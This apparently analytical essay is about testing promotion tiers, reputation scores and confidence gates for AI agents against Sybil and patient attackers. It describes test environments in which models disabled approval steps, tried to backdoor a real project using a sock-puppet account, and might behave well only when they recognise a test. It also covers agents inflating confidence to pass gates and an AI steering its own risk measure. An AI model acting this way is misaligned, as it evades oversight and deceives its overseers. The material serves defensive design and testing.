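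Some asymmetric scores resist fake identities. They are calculated from a particular starting point, such as the buyer who is asking or a set of accounts that the operator already trusts. In a maximum-flow score, for example, each link between two participants has a capacity, like the width of a pipe, which reflects how much one has paid or trusts the other. The score is the largest amount that could flow from the starting point to the candidate.

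Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) give a small example in *AgentValve*, a payment system for agent markets. A and C are honest agents, and B is an attacker with four fake identities, B₁ to B₄. Only two links lead from the honest side to the attacker's side, each with a capacity of 10. B can add more identities and raise the capacities among them to 1,000, but everything that reaches them must cross those two links, so the total can never exceed 20. Under an average rating, by contrast, B could post 4,000 perfect ratings by creating 4,000 fake identities.

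The limit on praise doesn't automatically limit complaints. In AgentValve, a payment reserves capacity along its route, and negative feedback destroys that capacity. A hostile buyer could route payments through honest agents and then complain about each one. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit each route to at most H links, so each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents. With a limit of four links, for example, $1 can destroy at most $3 of that capacity.

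Researchers still disagree about how much protection a score needs. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, propose stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's. For a tier scheme, this disagreement matters less than whether anyone has estimated what the attack would cost.

### What a false rating costs on a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate the agent by paying the ledger's transaction fee. Each agent's identity is a transferable token, so its owner can sell it.

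Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a study from June 2026, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their data run from the launch on January 29, 2026 (a few days later on the last two) to May 13. They cover 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. The study sets four conditions that a usable score must meet:

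- Ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A minority of hostile ratings cannot move the score at will.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation earns.

The registry met none of them. Raters used one label, "review", both for scores out of 5 and for scores out of 100. Some entered an agent's revenue in dollars in the field that others used for ratings. The field accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, so one rating can drastically change any average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to roughly zero.

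Restricting ratings to the range 0–100 would stop that trick but little other manipulation. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which extreme values affect less. But an attacker can control a median with only about as many ratings as the honest raters have posted. Rated agents had between 2.0 and 6.8 ratings on average, so an attacker would typically need only a few.

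At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. The few proofs didn't help because nobody verified them. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a proof of payment as coming from coordinated accounts, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

The table gives the main results, with the price of 1,000 false ratings worked out from the median fee.

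| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee per rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Price of 1,000 false ratings | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

These prices are for posting all the ratings from one account, which the registry allows. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. If a marketplace counted only one rating per account, the attacker would also have to fund 1,000 accounts.

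Most agents on the registry had little worth stealing. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, which was still 259 times the price of a rating. If the operator in the three-tier example imported ratings from such a registry, 200 false ratings would cost an attacker between $0.54 and $11, and the prize would be $5,000.

The standard's defenders can reasonably reply that its specification warns of Sybil attacks on unfiltered averages and relies on users to choose whose ratings to count. Xiong and colleagues answer that the services meant to do this filtering have not yet emerged.

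### How far to trust the flags

The figures for coordinated reviewers depend on one signal. The researchers traced which account first sent each reviewer money and flagged groups whose funding led back to a common source. This method can link unrelated people. For example, if an exchange or an app pays out from an ordinary account, its customers could look like one person with many wallets.

The rule can also miss attackers. It excludes money that arrives through a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, because such programs often serve many unrelated users. But one operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 reviewer accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The researchers found this group by tracing contract payments separately.

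Some of the largest flagged groups were probably coordinated, judging by their behaviour. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings, 73% of them exactly 70. But nobody can calculate the method's false-positive rate without a list of confirmed fakes. The percentages are best read as the share of reviewers who had a funding source in common, and on BNB Smart Chain that share, 59.2%, is only 45 accounts.

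Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. A script that gives nearly every agent a 70 will lower good agents' scores even if nobody intends it, so the drop isn't necessarily evidence of a campaign against rivals.

### What a test before launch could have found

Many of the study's findings follow from the registry's rules, so its designers could have obtained them without any users.

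| Finding | Available before launch? | How |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme rating overturns any average | Yes | Arithmetic on the permitted range |
| Ratings need no prior transaction | Yes | Reading the contract |
| A new account gets around the ban on rating oneself | Yes | Trying it on a test network |
| A rating costs a few cents or less | Approximately | Measuring the computation and multiplying by expected fees |
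| Most agents need five or fewer perfect ratings to reach 90 | Approximately | Guessing how many ratings a typical agent will have |
| The median traceable agent on Base received $0.70 | No | Depends on use |
| Between 59% and 91% of reviewers share a funding source | No | Depends on who turns up |

The warning in the specification shows that the designers already knew about the weakness. A cost test would have added the price of exploiting it. A launch team may accept the words "Sybil-prone" more readily than a figure of $2.70 per thousand false ratings.

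### Anduin: what resistance costs

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the payments company Circle, uses payments instead of ratings. Its dataset contains 66 million payments that buyers made through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services. The payments total $6.1 million across 157 days and 16 blockchains, with a median of one cent. Authorising a common payment through AgentValve costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is more than the median payment.

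Anduin scores a candidate provider by following payments from the buyer to the providers it already pays, then through those providers' other customers to the candidate. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $4. Two other customers have paid P $8 and $1, and each has paid the same amount to a candidate, Q. Under strict maximum flow, Q scores 4, because the buyer's $4 payment to P caps the total. A looser version applies the $4 cap to each customer separately and adds the results, so Q scores 4 + 1 = 5. An "amplified" version combines the two caps into a shared cap of $8, so Q scores 8.

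Now suppose Q's owner opens 1,000 fake accounts that each pay Q $1,000. The owner keeps the money, apart from transaction fees. These payments don't raise Q's score in any version, because none of the fake accounts has paid P. To give Q a score of 4, the fakes must pay at least $4 to P, which is honest and keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues proved that in all three versions a fraudulent provider's score cannot exceed what its owner has paid to outside providers, however many accounts the owner creates.

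To measure the price, they added a fraudulent provider to 90 days of real payments, allowed it unlimited fake buyers, and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given place in each buyer's ranking. They did this for 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 in total. To measure accuracy, they checked how often the top-ranked provider was the one the buyer tried next.

| Score | Correct first choice | Cost to rank first for all 813 buyers | Cost to reach the top 25 for all |
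|---|---|---|---|
| Total use by anyone | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by customers of the buyer's known providers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of such customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

If providers are ranked by total use, a fraudster could reach the top 25 for $310. First place costs far more, but only because the most popular providers are so far ahead. A tester who checked only first place would have chosen total use as the score, because it would have looked almost impossible to manipulate.

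Strict maximum flow is the most expensive to beat for a place in the top 25, but it ranks badly. The buyer's own spending caps every score, so for 78% of buyers, candidates tied. The amplified version is only slightly less accurate than counting customers and costs 23 times as much to beat for first place. Prost found a worse tradeoff in simulations of a publishing network. Ranking authors by their weakest signal lowered the rank of groups of fake accounts, but it also made rank a poorer guide to quality among honest accounts.

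The system puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A buyer with no payment history gets no ranking, and a new provider has no score until a customer of the buyer's known providers tries it. With 90 days of history, 9.3% of the tested buyers went on to choose a provider missing from their ranking, and the share rose to 29.5% with 15 days. These figures understate the problem because the test included only providers that at least two buyers had already paid. The test also didn't measure how long a good new provider would wait to be discovered.

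The guarantee also has gaps because it assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, and that no honest customer of those providers has ever paid the attacker. Ramji and colleagues treat any such payment as a sign of genuine service. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an owner who delivers 200 tiny real orders, or one who behaves well for months before cheating. The calculation also treats the attacker's payments as lost, although they buy services that the attacker might use or resell. Some buyers are also more attractive targets than the averages suggest. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but reaching the top of that buyer's ranking cost only $291.

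### Fixing a budget and measuring what it buys

A test for a tier scheme can reuse the method that produced Anduin's figures. If the scheme has a promotion threshold, the test can use that threshold instead of a rank.

1. Put a value on the tier. In the three-tier example this is $5,000, if the owner can keep the whole sum. Some rewards have no price tag. In the design that Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose, agents with a good reputation get wider access to data and tools. The operator can then use its own estimated loss from misuse.
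2. Give the testers several budgets, such as 10%, 50% and 100% of that value.
3. Let them spend each budget on the best attack they can find, using fake accounts, new names, mutual praise, complaints against a leading rival or a purchased identity. Record the largest change in score and rank, and whether it crosses a tier boundary.
4. Repeat the test for agents with short and long records, and for several target ranks.
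5. Run an honest newcomer through the same rule and count the tasks it needs to reach the same tier. If a repair doubles the attacker's cost and also doubles this number, the newcomers are paying for it.

The agent with 180 ratings averaging 4.5 needs 270 more ratings to reach Tier 3. If anyone can post a rating for $0.055, these cost about $15, and even the smallest budget covers them many times over. If the platform instead accepts a rating only after an order and charges a $6 fee on each order, a $500 budget buys 83 ratings, which raise the average to about 4.66 and leave the agent at Tier 2, while a $2,500 budget is enough for promotion. Repairing the old record costs about $1,920, including fake customer accounts, so it is cheaper for the owner to abandon it and raise a new identity to Tier 3 for the $1,500 given in the attack tree. The scheme therefore fails the test, and the owner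 can repeat the attack under another name.

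## Testing promotion rules against patient attackers

A patient owner can have the agent complete 200 real tasks, earn good ratings from real customers, and then misuse its $5,000 limit on its first day at Tier 3. Scores that resist fake accounts don't protect against this, because the ratings are genuine.

### What 200 clean tasks show

If an agent fails independently on a fraction f of its tasks, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

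(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.5% after 200 clean tasks, and about 6% after the 50 that Tier 2 requires. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean tasks. The three-tier rule allows ten one-star tasks in 200, and ten failures raise the limit to about 8%. Even at a 1.5% failure rate, an agent that loses the full $5,000 whenever it fails would lose an average of $75 per purchase.

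Serious misconduct can be too rare to show up in a record of this length. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the developer security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model was flagged 34 times for more serious violations. That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks, and an agent flagged at that rate would complete 200 tasks without a flag 88% of the time. In one flagged case, the model in effect promoted itself by enabling every available action and switching off the approval step for each before scheduling an automation.

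The rule of three also assumes that later tasks resemble earlier ones and that the agent doesn't choose when to fail. A promotion tends to break both assumptions. The first is doubtful, for example, when an agent goes from $25 jobs to $5,000 purchases.

A patient attacker violates the second assumption completely. Suppose that one agent in a hundred belongs to such an attacker and will behave perfectly until it reaches Tier 3, while the other 99 are honest and fail on 0.5% of tasks. All the attackers' agents will complete 200 clean tasks, but only 37% of the honest ones will, so the attackers' share rises from 1% of all agents to 2.7% of those with perfect records. Requiring a perfect record still screens out clumsy agents, since one that fails on 5% of tasks has less than one chance in 25,000 of completing 200 without a failure. But a perfect record is not evidence of good intentions, and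 in this example it makes an agent slightly more likely to belong to an attacker.

### When a model recognises the test

An agent may behave better under observation even if its owner hasn't planned it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh that absence alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it, but good test results can't rule this out, since a model that behaved well only during tests would produce the same results.

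The effect on a promotion rule can be large. Suppose an agent recognises observation in a share q of cases, behaves perfectly in all of those, and otherwise fails at rate f. Reviewers will see a failure rate of (1 − q)f, so 200 clean tasks show only that

f < 1.5% / (1 − q).

If the agent recognises observation 90% of the time, its failure rate when it believes itself unobserved could be as high as 15%. If it recognises observation more than 98.5% of the time, the record is consistent with any such failure rate up to 100%.

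At Tier 1, where a person approves every action, q is effectively 100%, so no number of clean tasks there sets a limit. Tier 2 tasks that reviewers check afterwards are more useful evidence, provided the agent could not tell which ones they would pick. A rule could require a minimum number of these before promotion to Tier 3.

### How much detection it takes to make abuse unprofitable

Let G be the owner's gain from abusing a tier, L the cost of re-earning the tier after losing it, and p the chance that the operator catches the abuse before the owner takes the gain. Abuse loses money on average when

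(1 − p)G < pL, or equivalently p > G/(G + L).

Suppose the platform lets a demoted agent return to Tier 3 after a short probation that costs its owner $100. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other rows vary the spending limit or the cost of returning. The $1,500 is the cost of a staged climb in the attack tree.

| Gain (G) | Cost of re-earning the tier (L) | Detection rate must exceed |
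|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 | 98% |
| $5,000 | $1,500 | 77% |
| $500 | $1,500 | 25% |
| $100 | $100 | 50% |

To catch more than 98% of abuse in time, somebody would have to check nearly every purchase, as in Tier 1. Capping the agent's authority at $100 lowers the requirement to 50%. Raising L to $5,000 could achieve the same, but L can't get that high if established accounts are for sale at $2,000, because no owner would pay more than that to regain their agent's status. A higher L also hurts honest owners whose agents the system demotes by mistake, while a lower spending limit only means some extra reviews for them.

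As in the attack tree, the cap has to apply to total unreviewed spending, since 50 purchases of $100 would bring G back to $5,000.

The formula assumes that an owner who gets the money out also keeps the tier. If the operator always discovers the abuse later and demotes the agent, the condition becomes (1 − p)G < L. With $5,000 at stake and a $100 cost to regain the tier, later demotion hardly helps, since p must still exceed 98%. With a $100 cap, however, any chance of stopping the purchase in time is enough. Reliable demotion after the fact is therefore much more valuable when the limit is low.

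### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

Some attackers want something worth far more than any spending limit. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of XZ Utils, a compression library that many Linux systems include. They then hid a backdoor in it that would have let them run commands on some of those systems without logging in.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and followed it with more good patches. Securelist, a security research site, counts over 500 patches from Jia Tan's account to several projects since early 2022. Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby and wrote that he had little capacity. Between April and June 2022, two other correspondents complained about slow progress and pressed him to hand over the project. They were probably fake identities, since their email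 addresses have turned up nowhere else.

By the end of December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The Intercept (2024) reported that, as co-maintainer, Jia Tan no longer needed anyone's approval. The backdoor went in almost fourteen months later, on February 23, 2024.

Waiting periods would have done little against Jia Tan, who waited about 60 weeks after obtaining the permission that mattered. The Cloud Security Alliance's ladder takes at least 14 weeks to climb. A minimum period still makes an attack less worthwhile for someone who wants quick money, so it belongs in the calculation of L, but a designer shouldn't count on it to expose attackers.

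Jia Tan also kept gaining authority after the promotion. In March 2023, Jia Tan published their first release and redirected reports from an automated bug-finding service to their own address. In January 2024, they gained control of the project's website. Each step could pass for routine maintenance, and none required a new decision about trust. But after the redirect, any warning from that service would reach the attacker first. In the formula's terms, Jia Tan had used the privilege to lower p. A tier scheme should therefore require a separate promotion for any right that lets an agent influence the evidence of its own misconduct, such as control of logs, complaints or alerts.

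The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor about a month after the first release that contained it. By then it had reached development versions of Debian and a beta version of Fedora, two widely used Linux distributions. Requiring a second person to approve each release would have stopped Jia Tan from publishing releases without review, but that person might still have missed the backdoor. The attacker had put part of it among test files that reviewers seldom read closely. Another part was only in the packaged release, not in the public source code, so the second reviewer would have had to inspect the package that users received.

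### AI agents that acquire contribution records

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed the maintainer of a JavaScript database, offering to start small and prove its quality. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent's account on the code-hosting site GitHub was only days old. The agent had already proposed 103 changes in 95 projects, and 22 of them had accepted 23 of the changes. The account's profile didn't disclose that it belonged to an AI. Socket called this "reputation farming" and argued that an agent can now build the kind of reputation Jia Tan spent years building, in far less time.

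The case doesn't fully support that. The accepted changes were harmless and had passed human review, and the profile advertised paid services, which would be reason enough to want a busy record. The agent averaged about one accepted change per project, whereas Jia Tan won over one maintainer and worked closely with him for months. A broad record seems to have become easy to build, but a close working relationship may still take time. Under a rule that only counts accepted tasks, like the one in the three-tier example, the broad record gets full credit.

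*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) describes another agent, which acted through a person's account with a record of legitimate activity in the Fedora project going back to at least 2016. Suspicious changes began on April 7, 2026, and a Fedora developer raised the alarm seven weeks later, on May 27. The account's owner said that someone had compromised his credentials. Before the alarm, the agent had reassigned and closed bug reports and proposed a wrong fix to Fedora's installer. When a maintainer objected, it kept replying until he gave in. The installer team later reversed that change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

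The developer who investigated found nothing that looked outright malicious, and the motive remains unknown. A commenter quoted in *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026) said only that an automated attack like the one on XZ might look much the same in its early stages. This is a problem for any rule based on conduct, because an operator that demotes every agent with this pattern will also demote some that are eager but harmless.

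Not every attack involves patience. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in a July 2026 cyber evaluation, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a real project and used a second account to vouch for itself. Screening newcomers helps with such cases, and open-source projects have started to do more of it. GitHub now lets maintainers accept proposed changes only from people they have already added to the project. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that this reduces the volume of poor submissions but leaves the trust problem unsolved, because the malicious XZ releases came from an account that was already trusted. Chiang considers review capacity and permission management the missing pieces.

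### Running a patient attacker before launch

If the promotion code depends only on records and dates, a test team can simulate a two-year attack like Jia Tan's by feeding the code an artificial history and moving the clock forward. One scripted agent might behave perfectly for 200 tasks and take $5,000 immediately after promotion. Another might wait until it has passed its first audit at Tier 3, and a third might start with small thefts and increase them. For each script, the team records how much the agent takes before the system reacts. The team should also test an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes, to see how often the system demotes it.

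Scripts test the rule, but they can't show how a particular model or owner will behave. To test that, the operator can place an unannounced opportunity for a large theft among ordinary tasks, while keeping control of the payment. The opportunity has to be as valuable as the real prize. An attacker who is waiting for $5,000 will behave honestly when offered $50, so a hundred honest results at $50 don't show what the agent would do at $5,000. The planted task also has to look like the rest, or the agent may recognise it. By the rule of three, 20 honest results at full value imply a failure rate below about 15% at that value, and 60 imply a rate below 5%.

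Changing the type of task tests an agent's competence as much as its honesty. Reid and colleagues note that agents are highly capable in some domains and much less so in others, and that small changes in wording can affect their performance. Software suits agents unusually well because programs can check the results and errors surface quickly. Agents struggle more in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can judge the work. An agent that earned its tier by fixing code should therefore have to do a sample of any new type of work under review before its permissions extend to that work.

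Random audits determine p directly. If reviewers check 10% of purchases before payment and recognise every abuse, they catch a single $5,000 theft 10% of the time. If the owner splits the $5,000 into ten purchases, reviewers catch at least one purchase 65% of the time. A sensible thief will take everything at once, so the chance of an audit should rise with the amount.

The audits also have to be unpredictable to someone who has watched them for months. The team can check this by trying to guess the next audits from the log of past ones. If reviewers check every tenth task, or never work weekends, the team will soon guess better than chance, and so would a patient attacker.

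### Demotion and false complaints

If the three-tier example demoted any agent whose average rating fell below 4.8, an attacker who first built up more good ratings could get away with more abuse. An agent with 200 five-star ratings would lose its tier after 11 one-star ratings, but one with 1,000 five-star ratings would keep its tier until the 53rd.

If the rule considers only the last 50 ratings, as the AWS score does with actions, three one-star ratings are enough for a demotion, however long the record is. But three false complaints would also demote an honest rival. At the attack tree's price of $15 per fake customer account, those complaints would cost $45 plus the price of three small orders.

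The operator can ease this conflict by reacting quickly but reversibly. A cluster of complaints could immediately lower the agent's spending limit, but only a person who has investigated them could take away its tier. To test this, the team submits a mix of true and false complaints and measures how much an abusive agent spends before its limit drops and how long an innocent one waits to get its limit back. The team should also file false complaints repeatedly against the same agent, since a rival may be satisfied with a series of short suspensions.

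A demotion may also fail to remove all the agent's rights. In the Fedora case, an administrator removed the account from its groups so it could no longer reassign or close bugs. But a GitHub account that probably belonged to the same agent was still active when the report appeared, and it had proposed changes to a component that handles administrative privileges. After demoting a test agent, the team should therefore try every right the agent used to have and check open sessions, stored credentials, queued payments and other accounts under the same owner. The team should also check whether anyone reviews the work the agent finished before the demotion.

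### A simulation that varies quality but not strategy

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a study from June 2026, simulates an organisation that keeps adjusting how far it follows an AI's investment advice. At each step it acts on a mixture,

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and works like a tier with many small steps. Dixon compared a rule that plans several steps ahead with five simpler ones, using 100 simulated runs for each of four kinds of AI. The score rewarded useful advice and penalised risky delegation.

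The planning rule scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good. Its lead was largest with the good AI, where it scored 0.0472 and the runner-up scored −0.0042. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that moved quickly back towards the reference did slightly better.

These four kinds of AI differ in quality. In a separate experiment, Dixon varied the confidence score that the AI reports, and this had no effect on α. The AI never observes α or changes its advice to influence α, and Dixon leaves strategic interaction among AI systems to future work. The results therefore support the rule for handling an AI of uncertain competence, but do not show how it would perform against an attacker.

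The fragile AI comes closest to a betrayal, because it fails during the simulation. Over 500 runs, the planning rule reduced the average worst fall in the portfolio's value from 34.8% to 12.5%. This was possible partly because warning signs appeared before the worst losses, 398 steps earlier in one experiment. A patient attacker would give no such warning. The study could easily be extended by adding an AI that gives good advice until α stops rising, then recommends whatever serves the attacker best.

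Such an AI might also be able to raise α itself. One influence on α is a risk measure,

risk = H(1 + D)C,

where H is the organisation's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, D is how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and C is the expected loss. When the measure rises, α tends to fall. But the AI's own probability estimates feed into the organisation's beliefs, so the AI partly controls the measure.

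Suppose there are two possible market conditions with equal losses, and the organisation initially considers them equally likely. If the AI also reports 50:50, H is 1, D is 0 and the risk equals C. If it reports 99:1, H falls to 0.08 and D rises to 0.64, so the risk is 0.13C. The AI has cut its measured risk by 87% without changing its confidence score, which the rule does not use. The rule also uses the AI's past reliability, which should expose an AI that is often certain and wrong, but not a patient attacker whose forecasts are accurate until the one that matters.

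## Testing gates that depend on an agent's stated confidence

Dixon's rule ignores the AI's reported confidence, but other designs let an agent act without approval if it reports a high enough chance of succeeding at the task. For example, a coding agent might commit its own change if it reports 92%, but have to send the change to a reviewer if it reports 60%.

Promoting an agent based on its track record gives it the same freedom on easy and hard tasks. A confidence gate can treat those tasks differently, but it relies on the agent's own stated confidence, and the agent may benefit from passing the gate.

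### Why an accuracy score rewards honesty

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its real chance of success. In the weaker sense, this only has to hold on average, so that 80% of the tasks where the agent reports 80% succeed. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 65% chance on the other half. If it reports 80% every time, it is calibrated in this sense, and it passes a gate with an 80% threshold on every task, including the hard half that the gate should stop. A gate needs calibration in the stronger sense, where the report matches the chance of success on each task. Lovén, Do and colleagues point out in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (May 2026) that common calibration audits measure only the weaker kind.

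The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. If the true chance is p and the agent reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The agent can't change the last term, p(1 − p), so it gets the lowest (best) expected score by reporting r = p. If the true chance is 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21 and a report of 0.8 has one of 0.22. A score is "strictly proper" if only an honest report gets the best expected result, as is the case here. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the contrasting example of a flat $5 payment for any forecast, which the forecaster receives whether or not the forecast is honest.

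### What a reward for autonomy changes

Now let w_C be the weight on the Brier penalty, and let the agent earn w_A whenever the gate lets it act, taking the task's own reward as 1. With a threshold of 0.8 and a true chance of 0.7, exaggerating costs 0.01 × w_C. If w_C is 1, any w_A above 0.01 makes it worthwhile. For a threshold t, exaggeration pays when

w_A > w_C(t − p)².

The agent therefore has an incentive to overstate its confidence when its chance of success is less than √(w_A/w_C) below the threshold. With a reward of 0.01, this covers tasks with a chance of success between 70% and 80%. With a reward of 0.25, the range is 30% to 80%. In each case the agent's best report is exactly 0.8, since a higher one increases the penalty without increasing the reward.

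A gate can also be gradual. If the chance of approval equals the report, the agent's expected payoff, leaving out the constant term, is

V(r) = −w_C(r − p)² + w_A r.

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2w_C(r − p) + w_A = 0, so

r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

With w_C at 1 and w_A at 0.1, every report is 0.05 too high, up to the maximum of 1. An operator who knew the weights could subtract the 0.05, but the gate would still be a poor filter because it would approve a task with a 30% chance of success 35% of the time.

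An agent can learn to exaggerate its confidence without working out how the gate operates. If a company trains it on completed tasks while the gate is running, blocked tasks earn nothing, so training rewards autonomy, even if nobody intended that, and favours reports that get through. If the gate has a sharp threshold, an exaggerated report that still falls below it earns nothing. Training that tries only small changes to the agent's reports may therefore leave an honest agent honest, while training that tries a wide range of reports is more likely to produce exaggeration that gets rewarded.

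### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues consider three goals. A helpful agent always chooses the action with the highest task reward, a calibrated one always reports its true chance of success, and an autonomous one always acts without approval. They assume that the agent knows its chances and the operator doesn't, and that on some tasks the best action's chance of success is below the gate's threshold. Under these assumptions, no agent can meet all three goals. If an agent chooses the best action on one of those tasks and reports its true chance of success, the gate will stop it from acting without approval.

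The theorem is little more than the observation that a working gate must sometimes stop an honest agent. How an agent might respond matters more for testing. It can accept the delay, overstate its confidence, or switch to an easier version of the task that it honestly expects to finish. Testers could easily miss the last response because the agent's reports remain accurate, even though a customer who asked for a full repair may get a patch.

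The operator can partly correct for inflation by raising the threshold. Suppose it wants to approve only tasks with at least an 80% chance, with w_A at 0.01 and w_C at 1. Lovén and colleagues show that a threshold of

0.8 + √(w_A/w_C) = 0.9

does this exactly. An agent with an 80% chance loses as much by claiming 90% as approval is worth, and an agent with a lower chance would lose more. The reports are still inflated, but the decisions are right.

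In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) extend this remedy to every strictly proper score and show that the gate can be gradual if it is steep enough. In this example, the chance of approval could rise from zero at 0.85 to certainty at 0.90, but any gentler slope would lead to some wrong decisions.

No threshold can exceed 1, so for a minimum chance of 80%, the remedy fails once w_A is more than 4% of w_C. At 9%, an agent with a 70% chance would find it worthwhile to claim certainty. The operator also has to know the ratio of the weights, and the reward for acting must be the same on every task. If the agent was already honest, the higher threshold blocks it on tasks it should be allowed to do, so the operator needs to measure the inflation before correcting for it.

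### An experiment without training

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. A separate program then chose one of up to 32 answers to each task, using the Brier penalty plus a bonus for clearing the gate. They tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed.

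When the program chose among 32 answers with no bonus, the average Brier score improved from about 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest bonus, four times the calibration weight, it worsened to about 0.39. On tasks the model usually failed, 65.8% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 when the threshold was 0.7, compared with 18.6% when there was no choice. The main results held for two other small models, and the effects of the bonus disappeared when the program chose at random.

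This confirms that selecting for a bonus produces the predicted pattern, which is not very surprising because the program's formula contained the bonus. The model never learned to exaggerate, and the outcome had no effect on it. The program also had access to the correct answers, which a gate in use would not have. Whether ordinary training produces the same pattern remains untested.

One abandoned version of the experiment may be more useful to a launch team. When the researchers asked the model to state its confidence in words, it claimed 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest, whether or not they were right. A gate that relied on those statements would have approved every answer at any threshold up to 95%, so a sensible first check is whether the agent's stated confidence varies at all.

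### How many outcomes it takes to notice

An operator could wait for failures to expose an exaggerating agent, but this is slow. If reports are too high by Δ, the number of outcomes needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ². Lovén and colleagues give a number that is always enough to keep both kinds of error, a false accusation and a missed exaggeration, below a chosen rate ε:

K = 2 ln(1/ε) / Δ².

With ε at 5%, the formula gives about 600 tasks for an inflation of 0.1 and 2,400 for 0.05. The formula is cautious, and for reports of 0.8 a standard approximation gives about 200 and 750. Even so, an agent could complete all 200 tasks in the three-tier example before anyone could reliably tell that it succeeds only 70% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

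False certainty is easier to catch because a single failure disproves it. An agent that reports 100% confidence but succeeds 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 29 tasks without a failure.

### Earlier work on forecasts that drive decisions

Economists and computer scientists had studied much the same conflict in forecasting. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that scoring a forecast for accuracy can stop rewarding honesty when the forecast determines the decision. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. The company pays only for improvements to the forecast for the option it chooses, because it never learns how the other would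 have turned out.

If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point from the company for correcting the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that a market of this kind can guarantee honest forecasts only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, however small. The company must also adjust the scores for those chances, for example by dividing each score by the probability of choosing the option it took. A confidence gate would have to occasionally let through a task that the agent expected to fail, which is acceptable for a draft email but not for a $5,000 purchase.

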